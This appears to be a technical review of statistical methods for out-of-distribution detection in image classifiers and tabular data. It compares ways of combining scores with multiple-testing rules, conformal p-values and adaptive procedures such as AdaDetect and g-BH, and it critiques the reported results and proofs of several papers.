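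The lead over Bonferroni is small, averaging 1.4 percentage points with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and 0.7 with SVHN. The two tests tie on iSUN in the SVHN experiments. The two largest gaps, both about 3.5 points, occur with DenseNet, one when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution data and SVHN supplies the unfamiliar images, and the other when the datasets are swapped.

The energy baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. Magesh and colleagues set its temperature T to 100, on the grounds that the score is not sensitive to T. But when T is much larger than the logits, the energy formula is close to a constant minus the average logit. Adding the same number to every logit changes that average without changing the softmax probabilities, so ordinary training has no direct reason to make it informative. (The paper also describes the formula's inputs as softmax scores, whereas Liu and colleagues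 used logits.)

### What the 10% refers to

Magesh and colleagues do not explain how they obtained a false alarm probability of 10% for the combined test. They may have set the nominal level α to 10%, or scaled the thresholds until the test flagged 10% of ordinary images. Scaling seems more likely, because they also report AUROCs, which require measured false alarm rates over the whole range of thresholds.

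If the researchers scaled the thresholds, the table shows how well the combined test separates familiar from unfamiliar images, but not how many unfamiliar images it would detect with the lower thresholds its guarantee requires. If they used the nominal level instead, the true false alarm rate was probably below 10%, and the comparison is unfair to their own method.

The paper leaves unclear whether the networks also trained on the calibration images, which would undermine the false alarm guarantee. This overlap would matter less for the detection rates if the 10% was a measured rate.

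### Harder with a hundred classes

In an appendix, Magesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. They left out the energy score, which they did not expect to work well with so many classes. The combined test detected only 72.8% of the house-number images on ResNet34 and 70.8% on DenseNet, but 85–93% of the ImageNet and LSUN images.

It also caught more than 99% of iSUN pictures on both networks. On ResNet34, the iSUN and LSUN results differ by nearly 15 points, which is odd because they were never more than 1.5 points apart in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The paper gives no reason for the difference.

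Combining scores can lower the detection rate in these harder cases. On DenseNet, the summed Gram deviation alone detected 77.9% of house-number images, seven percentage points more than the full combination. The Mahalanobis scores were weak there, and including them made the thresholds for the Gram scores stricter.

Separate tests can also detect fewer unfamiliar images than a plain sum. With ResNet34, the sum of the five Gram deviations caught 78.4% of LSUN images, while the BH-style test on the same deviations caught 66.6%. This would be expected if the images look only slightly unusual at each layer.

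### The same score at every layer

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares several combination rules. Its method, MLOD, computes one kind of score at several layers of a network and turns each value into a p-value. It then combines the p-values with BH, an adaptive version of BH, Benjamini-Yekutieli, Fisher's test or the Cauchy combination test.

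The Cauchy test has not come up before. It averages the values

tan((0.5 − p_i)·π)

and flags the input if the average is large. A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0 and a p-value of 0.001 contributes 318, so a single very small p-value can decide the result. For an ordinary input, each term follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails. The average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, and so does the average of identical ones, which is why the test tolerates dependence fairly well.

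The score was the distance from an image's features to those of its 50th nearest training image, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average detection rate across five OOD datasets, at a false alarm rate of about 5%.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 75.9% | 32.2% |
| BH | 89.3% | 54.4% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 89.4% | 54.5% |
| Cauchy | 90.5% | 58.4% |
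| Fisher | 92.5% | 65.2% |

Fisher's test did best on both datasets, as it did across layers in the Haroush experiments. BH and Benjamini-Yekutieli almost tied, as expected, because their thresholds differ only by a constant factor, so they flag the same images once both have the same false alarm rate.

For the same reason, BH and Benjamini-Yekutieli should have equal AUROCs. In another MLOD experiment, with softmax confidence as the score, Li and colleagues report 92.6% for BH and 67.7% for Benjamini-Yekutieli. The results probably differ because they raised α only to 1. At that value, Benjamini-Yekutieli still flags too few images to trace the whole curve, so MLOD's AUROCs for it are best ignored.

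The choice of score matters too. On another network, MSDNet, Fisher's test raised the average detection rate of softmax confidence only from 49.8% to 51.2%. With the energy score, it lowered the detection rate for images of house numbers from 65.9% to 60.0%.

MLOD's only guarantee is that each single p-value is valid. Li and colleagues prove that an ordinary image's p-value at any one layer is uniformly distributed, but they don't prove that the combined test keeps to its significance level when the layers depend on one another. MLOD uses Fisher's usual cut-off, which assumes that the layers are independent.

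### One score from many networks

Combining layers cannot restore information that the network has discarded. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a "zoo" of networks with different architectures and training methods. Its detector, ZODE, computes the same score with each network, converts the scores to p-values and flags the image if BH rejects any hypothesis. This is Simes' test with one p-value per network and no harmonic sum.

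The paper's theorem limits the false alarm probability to α if an ordinary image's scores are independent across networks. The theorem is correct, but its printed proof contains an error. The proof's formula for the probability that an ordinary image passes gives 1.85 for two networks at the 5% level, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Simes' 1986 result gives the correct value, exactly 1 − α for independent, uniform p-values.

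Independence is a strong assumption for networks that process the same image. A certain kind of positive dependence would be enough for Simes' test, but Xue and colleagues do not prove that it holds and rely on measured false alarm rates instead.

On CIFAR-10 that rate was 5.0%, matching the target. With seven networks and the nearest-neighbour distance as the score, ZODE detected an average of 96.2% of images across five OOD sets, compared with 89.0% for the best single network. The improvement was larger on CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10, with ZODE detecting 81.7% and the best single network 61.2%.

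These CIFAR-10 figures look almost too good. Xue and colleagues also tried a naive rule that flags an image if any of the seven networks flags it at the 5% level. If the networks' errors were independent, this rule would falsely flag 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30.2% of familiar images, and the paper reports 30.1%. Similarly, multiplying the seven miss rates for Places365, a set of scene photographs, gives 0.13%, and the paper reports 0.14%.

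Such independence is surprising for networks of similar design trained on the same photographs. An ordinary image that gets an unusual score from one ResNet will usually get a somewhat unusual score from another. A simple explanation would be that the image order was mixed up, so that the seven p-values combined for each image came from seven different images. The published figures are not enough to confirm or rule this out, and not every OOD set shows the pattern (on iSUN, the naive rule missed far more images than independence predicts). Still, the CIFAR-10 results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

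### Full-size photographs

The ImageNet results do not have this problem, since the networks' errors there clearly overlap. *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a set of six networks with ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the in-distribution data. The six included DINOv2, a large network that learns image features without labels, and a ResNet50 trained to place images of the same class close together.

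| OOD images | ResNet50 alone | DINOv2 alone | ZODE, six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 69.5% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.3% | 70.2% | 58.3% |
| Places (scenes) | 41.2% | 61.5% | 50.6% |
| Textures | 84.5% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| Average | 61.6% | 73.0% | 75.9% |

On average, the combination beat DINOv2 by less than three points. It gained over 32 points on textures but lost about 11 or 12 on each set of scenes. The losses occurred because DINOv2 faces a stricter threshold in the combination. On its own, it can flag an image with a p-value of up to 0.05. In a zoo of six networks at a nominal level of 6.5%, it needs a p-value of about 0.011 or lower unless other networks also give the image low p-values, which they often don't for scenes.

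The comparison also favours ZODE. Xue and colleagues chose the nominal level of 6.5% because it brought the measured false alarm rate close to 5% (5.3%). For every network except the ResNet50, they also chose the number of neighbours in the distance score to minimise the share of missed OOD images. Computing that share requires OOD images, so the method as tested used OOD data, which the paper sets out to avoid.

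In the same experiments, Xue and colleagues replaced BH with the Benjamini-Yekutieli thresholds that the Magesh procedure builds on, which protect against arbitrary dependence. False alarms fell from 5.3% to 1.8%, and average detection fell from 75.9% to 57.8%. The two versions rank images in the same order, so they tell images apart equally well, but the correction made the detector stricter than the target required. False alarms were already close to the target under BH, so the extra protection had little benefit here.

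Even the better setting misses half of the Places images. Results above 95% on shrunken photographs are therefore weak evidence about performance on full-size scenes. The ImageNet figures date from 2024, so they do not measure what the strongest image networks of 2026 could do.

### Adding up standardised scores

Reehorst and Schniter combine scores with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed scores are under two hypotheses. They first convert each p-value into a z-value, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.023 becomes 2.

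For an ordinary image, each z-value should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For an OOD image, the model assumes that every z-value has a mean of at least ε, a small positive number. The actual means are unknown, so the test uses the values that fit the image best. This gives each z-value the contribution

- z²/2, if z is at least ε;
- ε·z − ε²/2, if z is smaller.

The test flags the image if the sum of the contributions is large enough. With ε = 0.25, which Reehorst and Schniter use throughout, a z-value of 2 adds 2.0 and a z-value of −2 subtracts only 0.53. In Stouffer's method, which simply sums the z-values, the two would cancel. The likelihood ratio therefore lets weak evidence add up while limiting how much a very typical score can offset an unusual one.

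The formula treats the scores as independent, though Reehorst and Schniter don't expect them to be. This can reduce power, but their false alarm guarantee still holds.

The method was tested on six kinds of score, each computed on the image in four rotations, for a total of 24. The scores came from networks that had learned to recognise altered versions of the same picture. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the average AUROC over four OOD sets was as follows:

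| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 96.8% |
| Fisher | 96.7% |
| Stouffer | 96.7% |
| Simes / BH | 95.6% |
| Bonferroni | 95.5% |

The likelihood ratio clearly beats BH and Bonferroni but leads Fisher's test by only 0.07 percentage points. At a 5% false alarm rate, Stouffer's method had the highest detection rate on CIFAR-10, just ahead of the likelihood ratio and Fisher's test, which tied. Those two also tied for first place with SVHN as the in-distribution data. The main difference is therefore between rules that add up evidence and rules that look for a few extreme values. With four rotations of each image, an OOD image probably shifts many scores a little, which favors the rules that add up evidence.

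In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the likelihood ratio, which combines 24 scores, detected 86.2% of OOD images on average. SupCSI, whose scores it extends, detected 82.4% with its own way of combining them. The additional scores helped on the easy OOD sets but hurt on the hard one, CIFAR-100, where the likelihood ratio detected 54.3% of images and SupCSI detected 59.8%.

Reehorst and Schniter measured these rates using cut-offs they set on the test images to give 5% false alarms, not using the procedure their guarantee covers. With several thousand validation images, the difference should be small.

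### Testing the noise behind an image

The methods described so far start from classifiers or feature extractors. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, instead use a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that turns random noise into images through a smooth, reversible transformation. In reverse, the flow maps a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, to 3,072 noise values. If the flow is accurate, the noise values for an ordinary image look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

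A flow can also calculate the likelihood of an image, but low likelihood is a very poor sign that the image is unfamiliar. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood separates CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.105, which means that a random house number usually has a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a distribution's most likely points need not be typical of its samples. The densest point of a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is the origin, yet nearly all draws lie about 55 units from it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) blame errors in the fitted model instead.

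Bomatter and colleagues avoid likelihood and run two tests on the noise values:

1. The Anderson-Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the 3,072 values departs from a standard normal distribution.
2. A spectral statistic looks for repeating patterns. It breaks the values down into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. For pure noise the ratio is about 1, and regular patterns push it higher.

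For each of the two statistics, the method computes the share of calibration images whose value is no larger than the new image's, then keeps the larger share. This is the same as keeping the smaller of two p-values, as the Bonferroni correction does.

Bomatter and colleagues offer a proof that calibrating on in-distribution images controls the false alarm rate. An inaccurate flow, like any other poor score, can make OOD images harder to detect, but the false alarm rate stays controlled.

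With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the method has an AUROC of 0.946 on house numbers but only 0.671 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. When the flow is trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 0.910. On 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur or snow, the average AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the best other likelihood-based method. Reduced contrast is the hardest to detect, at 0.60.

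The method also gives high scores to some ordinary pictures with large plain backgrounds. The flow fails to turn these backgrounds into proper noise, and they remain visible in the noise values. This failure comes from the flow, not the test, so a better flow might fix it.

The result on portraits is poor partly because the images were prepared in a way that avoids giving the detector an artificial clue. The portraits are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so one set has to be resized to match the other. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose AUROC for this pair was 0.999 when the experimenters enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, because it was detecting the resulting blur. When they shrank the portraits instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502, no better than guessing. Several OOD sets in the Magesh experiments also contain resized photographs, and resizing may have left traces that make them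 easier to detect.

### Why no method can promise detection

Magesh and colleagues cite an argument by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that for any single score, one can construct an OOD distribution on which it performs poorly. If so, a better score might improve poor results on one dataset, but it would still perform poorly on some other distribution.

We can see why with any detector that flags 10% of ordinary inputs. If we remove every flagged input, the rest follow a new distribution because a tenth of the original is missing. The detector catches none of these inputs. If we keep only the flagged inputs instead, it catches them all.

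The original distribution is a mixture of these two, with weights of 90% and 10%. The detector's average power over them, with the same weights, is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%

which is what flagging inputs at random would achieve. A different detector would do better on the first distribution only by flagging some of its inputs, and at the same false alarm rate it would have to pass some inputs from the second.

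This argument also applies to combined scores, because the construction requires only a test that divides all possible inputs into those it flags and those it passes. A combined test does this however many scores it uses.

The undetectable inputs here are ordinary images, which nobody wants to flag. A guarantee of detection would therefore need an assumption about which OOD inputs matter. Without one, "OOD" covers every distribution other than the original, including many harmless ones.

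Images that are plainly different but have ordinary scores are a more serious problem. Eleven scores reduce an image's 3,072 pixel values to eleven numbers, so very different images can have the same scores. If some kind of OOD image produces the same joint distribution of scores as ordinary images, no rule for combining those scores can flag it more often than it flags ordinary images. Additional scores do help here, because an image must look ordinary in more ways to go undetected, but they never cover every kind of OOD input. Even the noise test, whose flow keeps all the information in the image, checks only two properties of the noise.

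In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) prove that in several settings, including the one with no restriction on the OOD distribution, a learner trained only on in-distribution examples cannot come as close as desired to the best available detector, however many examples it is given. They also identify restricted settings in which it can.

The difficulty is clearest where the two distributions overlap. Suppose a certain kind of blurred photograph is rare but present among ordinary inputs. The best detector passes these photographs if OOD inputs never look like them, and flags them if most OOD inputs do. The in-distribution data are identical in both cases, so the learner cannot use them to determine which detector to choose, however much data it has. The same limit applies when the detector combines several scores, because the available data are the same.

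ZODE has a second theorem that seems to contradict all this. It states that with enough networks in the zoo, the detector catches an OOD input with high probability. But the theorem assumes that a fixed share π of the networks can recognise the input, and that their p-values crowd close enough to zero. If g is the density of those p-values at zero, where an ordinary input has a density of 1, the condition is

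(1 − π) + π·g > 1/α

At α = 0.05, if half of the networks can recognise the input, g must exceed 39. This means those networks must produce p-values near zero more than 39 times as often as they would for an ordinary input. A developer can check this for OOD images in a benchmark, but not for those the system will encounter after deployment.

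## Learning the score from the inputs under test: AdaDetect

A score fixed in advance, like those in the Bates procedure, can miss the kind of OOD input that arrives. Suppose the reference data are handwritten 4s and the OOD inputs are 9s. A closed loop at the top distinguishes them better than slanted or thick strokes do. We can learn this from a batch of new pictures that includes a hundred 9s, even if the pictures are unlabelled, but not from pictures of 4s alone.

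Marandon, Lei, Mary and Roquain propose AdaDetect in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*. The method learns its score partly from the batch under test and still controls the FDR. With a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, it caught 93% of the 9s. The procedure of Bates and colleagues caught 3%, using a score from a similar network trained only on 4s.

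### Training on a mixture

AdaDetect splits the reference data into k training examples and ℓ calibration examples. When a batch of m test inputs arrives, it takes five steps:

1. Put the calibration examples and the test inputs into one mixed group, without marking which is which.
2. Train a classifier to tell the training examples from the mixed group.
3. Score every point in the mixed group by the classifier's probability that it belongs there.
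4. Compute a conformal p-value for each test input by comparing its score with the ℓ calibration scores.
5. Apply BH.

Most of the mixed group is ordinary too, but ordinary points look the same in both groups, so only the OOD inputs help the classifier tell the groups apart.

In the main experiments, there were 4,000 training examples, 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, 100 of them OOD. The mixed group therefore held 1,900 ordinary points and 100 OOD ones. For an input that could only be ordinary, an ideal classifier would give a probability of 1,900/5,900, or 32%. For a kind of input that is 100 times as common among OOD inputs as among ordinary ones, it would give

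(1,900 + 100 × 100) / (5,900 + 100 × 100) = 75%

Conformal p-values use only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that neither number is the probability that the input is OOD. The classifier's probability rises with the ratio of the OOD density to the ordinary density. Marandon and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by this density ratio gives the highest possible power at a given ratio of expected false flags to expected flags, a quantity closely related to the FDR.

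A larger calibration set allows smaller p-values, but it also dilutes the OOD inputs in the mixed group. Marandon and colleagues recommend making the calibration set as large as the batch when enough reference data are available.

### Why the batch can serve twice

AdaDetect uses the test inputs to train the score and then tests them with it, which would normally invalidate the p-values. It keeps them valid by requiring that the trained classifier stay the same when the points in the mixed group are reordered.

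This is enough because swapping a calibration example with an ordinary test input leaves the same points in the mixed group. Training therefore produces the same classifier, and the two points exchange scores. If the ordinary data are exchangeable, the swap also leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The scores of ordinary points in the mixed group are then exchangeable, so the p-values are valid by the usual rank argument.

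Marandon and colleagues also prove that these p-values have the positive dependence (PRDS) that BH needs, so the FDR has the same upper bound as with a fixed score. The guarantee is marginal and holds however bad the classifier is.

Control fails if the learner can tell calibration examples from test inputs. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples, ten ordinary test inputs and a 10% target. The developers put all the reference data, including the calibration examples, in one class and the test inputs in the other. A classifier flexible enough to memorise its training data then gives every calibration example a score of 0 and every test input a score of 1. Each test input gets p = 1/100 = 0.01, which meets even the strictest BH threshold, 0.10 × 1/10, so BH wrongly flags all ten.

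Under AdaDetect's labels, the same classifier would give all 109 mixed points a score of 1. Every p-value would be 1, and BH would flag nothing. Overfitting costs AdaDetect power but does not produce extra false flags. (This relies on counting ties against the test input. The p-value formula in the paper's algorithm counts only calibration scores strictly above the new one, which is safe only without ties, as the paper assumes.)

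A much subtler leak occurs in Marandon and colleagues' application to variable stars, which includes a score that measures how far a star's colours lie from the mean of the calibration stars. Each calibration star contributes to that mean, so it tends to lie closer to it than a new star does. With ten calibration examples, the squared distance from the mean is on average 0.9 times the variance for a calibration example and 1.1 times for a new ordinary one. With 1,000 examples the difference is tiny, but the exact guarantee is still lost. Taking the mean over the calibration and test stars together would restore the guarantee.

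### Results on six datasets

Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect with a 10% FDR target and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table compares its power with that of the Bates procedure, which used an isolation forest trained only on ordinary examples.

| Dataset | Isolation forest, fixed score | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, neural network | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
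| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 76% | 85% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 52% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 11% | 40% |
| MNIST (4s and 9s) | 0% | 3% | 1% | 52% |

The measured FDR was at most 10% for every method on every dataset. The gains in power were large but depended heavily on the classifier. The random forest was the best of the three on four datasets and nearly useless on the other two. The support vector machine did best on those two, even though its usual training objective does not, in theory, lead to the optimal ranking.

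The baseline's performance also varies with the set-up. Bates and colleagues' isolation forest found nearly all the outliers on Shuttle under a looser target.

Trying several classifiers on the batch and keeping the one that flags the most inputs would break the guarantee. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) simulated this with up to 100 models in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, and the false alarm rate rose above its nominal 10%.

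AdaDetect's safe alternative is to split the training examples again, treat the whole mixed group as if it were the test batch, and pick the classifier that flags the most points in it. The choice doesn't depend on the order of the points in the mixed group, so the guarantee still holds. For the neural network, this raised power from 52% to 74% on KDDCup99 but lowered it from 47% to 42% on Mammography.

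### Avoiding the split

AdaDetect's flags depend on how the reference data are split, so an analyst could try several splits and report the most convenient one. *Derandomized Novelty Detection with FDR Control via Conformal E-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) combines the results of many splits rather than relying on one.

They use e-values, which are non-negative numbers computed from the data. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value's expected value is at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The average of several e-values is also an e-value. The e-BH procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the k inputs with the largest e-values. It controls the FDR however the e-values depend on each other. But an input's e-value can be zero in some splits, which lowers its average, so averaging weakens all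 but the clearest signals.

*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2025) avoids splitting the reference data. The simplest version of the method trains an outlier detector, without labels, on all the reference data and the batch together, then uses all n reference examples for calibration. Training ignores the order of all these points, so BH controls the FDR. The drawback is that the detector also trains on the OOD inputs, which may make them look more normal.

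A more flexible version trains a separate scorer for each test input. Training must ignore the order of the reference examples and that one input, but it can use the rest of the batch freely, for example to choose a model. The p-values then come from different scorers and need not be positively dependent, and Lee, Popov and Ren give an example in which BH exceeds its FDR target. They therefore use e-BH, with the e-value

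e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of reference scores at or above T)

for an input that scores at least T, and 0 otherwise. The method sets the cut-off T as low as an estimate of the false share allows. Suppose there are 150 reference examples, two of which score above T, and ten of 50 test inputs do too. If all ten scorers give these same counts, each of the ten inputs has an e-value of 151/3 = 50.3. At a 10% target, e-BH needs 50/(0.10 × 10) = 50 for ten flags, so it flags all ten.

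The full-data approach helps when reference data are scarce. Lee, Popov and Ren simulated 150 reference examples with 50 features each and batches of 50 or 200 inputs, 20% or 40% of them OOD. The single-scorer version had the highest power at every signal strength, and AdaDetect had the lowest power in all the experiments. AdaDetect's good results above came from 5,000 reference examples, whereas here its classifier had few examples from which to learn to separate two groups in 50 dimensions.

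They also tested the flexible version on prompts to language models. The reference set held 2,000 harmless prompts, and each batch had 80 harmless and 20 malicious ones. The method combined the three most promising of twelve scorers for each prompt, after raising the e-values as far as their validity allows. It performed nearly as well as the best single scorer chosen in hindsight, and it generally beat methods that split the reference data and use a fixed score.

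The flexible version needs m model fits per batch. If each scorer must also leave out the point it scores, the number rises to m(n + 2), or 7,600 for 50 test inputs and 150 reference examples.

### When some OOD examples have labels

A bank with records of past fraud can train a classifier on ordinary and fraudulent transactions and calibrate its output as usual. This is valid, but Liang and colleagues found that such classifiers can do worse than one-class ones when there are few labelled OOD examples. Their integrative p-values combine both sources of evidence.

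For each input, the method computes two preliminary p-values. The first, u_0, compares the input with ordinary calibration examples and is small if the input looks unlike them. The second, u_1, compares it with labelled OOD examples and is small if it looks unlike those. The method then takes the ratio

r = u_0 / u_1

A transaction with u_0 = 0.04 and u_1 = 0.80 looks unusual and resembles known fraud, so its ratio is 0.05. One with u_0 = 0.04 and u_1 = 0.05 resembles neither group, and its ratio is 0.80.

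The ratio is not a p-value, so the method also computes it for the ordinary calibration examples and ranks the new input among them. If nine of 999 calibration examples have a ratio of 0.05 or less, the first transaction gets a final p-value of (1 + 9)/1000 = 0.01. This p-value is valid even if the labelled OOD examples are unrepresentative, because validity depends only on the ordinary data being exchangeable. The test can still lose power, because the ratio can understate the evidence against a new kind of OOD input that looks unlike the labelled ones, as with the second transaction.

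Labelled examples can also show that a score ranks inputs in the wrong order. In one simulation, the OOD inputs were more tightly clustered than the ordinary ones, and one-class classifiers rated them as more typical. Standard conformal p-values then had no power, but the integrative method could detect the problem and reverse the score.

Liang and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of ten animal species, with hamsters and guinea pigs as the ordinary data. They compared it with two benchmarks, the best one-class model and the best two-class model, both chosen in hindsight. The method often did nearly as well as the better benchmark and sometimes beat both. On two medical datasets, the best two-class model did better than the method.

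In a batch of inputs, each integrative p-value uses a slightly different ranking, so the proof that BH controls the false discovery rate no longer applies. Liang and colleagues restore the guarantee with conditional calibration. For each input, the method adds that input to the calibration set, sets its p-value to zero and counts how many inputs BH would flag. That count sets the input's threshold, and the method randomly drops some flags if the counts are inconsistent. In their simulations, plain BH also kept the false discovery rate within the target and had somewhat more power.

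### When OOD inputs cluster

Attacks on a computer network may concentrate at certain hours, and defects may concentrate in one part of an image. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use such side information to give each input a weight w, which is larger where OOD inputs seem common, and divide the input's p-value by w. A p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.005 for an input from an hour when attacks seem common (w = 4) and 0.04 for one from an hour when they seem rare (w = 0.5).

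Learning the weights from the batch is risky. If a few ordinary inputs from the same hour have low p-values by chance, that hour gets a large weight, which lowers their p-values further without a similar adjustment to the calibration examples.

Sun and colleagues solve this by pairing every test input with an ordinary reference example that they have set aside. Both get the same weight. The weights may depend on the whole batch, but they must not change if any input trades places with its partner. An ordinary input and its partner are then equally likely to have the smaller weighted p-value.

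This gives a running estimate of the errors. At any cut-off t, count the pairs in which the smaller weighted p-value is at most t and belongs to the test input, and those in which it belongs to the partner. The estimated false share is

(1 + pairs won by partners) / (pairs won by test inputs)

The method picks the largest cut-off at which this estimate is at most α and flags the test inputs that win their pairs at that cut-off. With 40 wins for test inputs and three for partners, the estimate is (3 + 1)/40 = 10%. Sun and colleagues prove that the procedure controls the FDR.

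The method needs m extra reference examples as partners. At a 10% target, it flags either no inputs or at least ten, and unlike with BH, more calibration data cannot lower this minimum. The proof also assumes that the side information does not affect what ordinary inputs look like. If normal network traffic differs between day and night, a daytime partner is not a fair comparison for a nighttime input.

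### The price of learning from the batch

AdaDetect cannot test an input until the whole batch has arrived, and it has to train a new classifier for every batch. Inputs that arrive one at a time and need immediate decisions therefore require a different procedure. The other inputs in a batch can change an input's p-value as well as whether BH flags it, which makes an individual flag harder to explain.

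Power also depends on the number of OOD inputs in the batch. BH already needs a minimum number of flags when the calibration set is small, and AdaDetect also needs enough OOD inputs to learn from. In the theory of Marandon and colleagues, near-optimal power requires the number of OOD inputs to be large compared with the square root of the batch size, and more flexible classifiers need more OOD inputs. A classifier can learn almost nothing from three OOD inputs in a batch of 1,000. Marandon and colleagues suggest including one-class scores among the candidates when OOD inputs may be rare.

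Learning from the batch also makes the method more sensitive to changes in the ordinary data. If a new camera makes every picture slightly darker, a fixed score may barely change. But AdaDetect's classifier, which is trained to separate old examples from a group that includes the new pictures, can learn to recognise darkness. The calibration examples come from the old camera, so they score low, and AdaDetect may flag many ordinary new pictures.

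## Decision rules for batches and streams: g-BH and g-LOND

AdaDetect improves the score and keeps the BH rule unchanged. Xinsong Ma, Weiwei Liu and colleagues think OOD researchers have focused on powerful scores and neglected the rule that turns a score into a decision. They propose g-BH for a batch of inputs, eg-BH for a batch with few calibration examples, and g-LOND for a stream.

### From a fixed cut-off to g-BH

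The usual rule is a fixed cut-off that doesn't change with later inputs. *DSDE* (2024), a method for choosing among several networks, sets it so that a share α of in-distribution scores falls on the unusual side.

In *A Provable Decision Rule for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu (2024) instead test the usual null hypothesis that an input is in-distribution. They apply a generalised BH procedure, g-BH, to empirical p-values and prove that it controls the FDR at a preset level.

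Bates and colleagues proved that plain BH already controls the FDR for conformal p-values, so FDR control alone gives no reason to generalise the procedure. The hypothesis-testing view also predates 2024. Haroush and colleagues took it in 2021, and in 2022 Xue and colleagues used BH to turn the p-values of several networks into a decision.

Ma, Wu and Liu (2025), in *A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, nevertheless credit the g-BH paper as the first to point out that decision rules are neglected. That seems too generous, although the complaint is fair. Papers on new scores mostly report AUROCs and detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate, and neither gives users a cut-off with a guarantee.

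*DSDE* approximates the p-value by the share of reference scores at least as unusual as the new one, without the "+1" of the conformal formula. The difference is tiny for a single input, but it would stop BH from controlling the FDR, because an ordinary input more extreme than every calibration example gets p = 0, which is below every BH threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 ordinary test inputs, the most extreme of the 2,000 is equally likely to be in either group. BH would therefore raise a false flag in half of all such batches, even with an FDR target of 1%. With the "+1", the empirical p-value is the conformal one, and the theorem of Bates and colleagues applies.

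### Which error tends to zero?

Ma and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected false positive rate of g-BH, which indicates that the rate tends to zero when the scores belong to a "tailed generalized Gaussian" family.

This would mean that false alarms disappear if "positive" meant flagged as OOD, but Ma and colleagues almost certainly count in-distribution inputs as the positives, as Xue and colleagues do. The evidence is that the 2025 paper proves g-BH's expected true positive rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution that depends on the level and the size of the set. That makes sense for the share of ordinary inputs that pass, whereas the share of OOD inputs caught would also depend on what the OOD inputs look like.

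Their false positives are therefore OOD inputs that pass, and the result is about power: g-BH catches a share of OOD inputs that tends to 100%. (A false discovery, meaning an ordinary input that BH flags, is a false negative in this convention.)

A generalised Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−|x|^γ/γ), up to shifting and rescaling. Setting γ = 2 gives the normal distribution, and smaller values give heavier tails. Most network scores don't follow a distribution of this kind. For example, softmax confidence can't exceed 1, and a Gram deviation can't be negative.

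This matters less than it seems to, because conformal p-values depend only on the order of the scores. If the ordinary scores are continuous, one can always stretch the scale to make them exactly normal without changing any p-value. The position of the OOD scores on the stretched scale matters more.

The miss rate tends to zero only if the gap between ordinary and OOD scores keeps growing. Suppose ordinary scores are standard normal, OOD scores are normal with mean 3 and the same variance, and 1% of inputs are OOD. If the batch and the calibration set are both very large, plain BH with a 10% target puts the cut-off near 3.35 and catches 36% of the OOD inputs. Adding more inputs doesn't change that. With a gap of 5, BH would catch 97%.

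Real OOD inputs may score almost the same as in-distribution inputs. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Haroush test was barely better than random flagging at detecting CIFAR-10 images, so a better decision rule would have made little difference.

### Small calibration sets

The Beta result of Ma and colleagues closely resembles the distribution that Bates and colleagues used for a fixed cut-off. In plain BH the cut-off depends on the batch, so that distribution is exact only in special cases, such as a batch of one. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small calibration set tends to degrade g-BH.

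With 19 calibration examples and a fixed level of 5%, one calibration set in ten produces a detector that accepts less than 88.6% of ordinary inputs. Small sets also reduce power, because their coarse p-values raise the minimum number of inputs BH must flag if it flags any.

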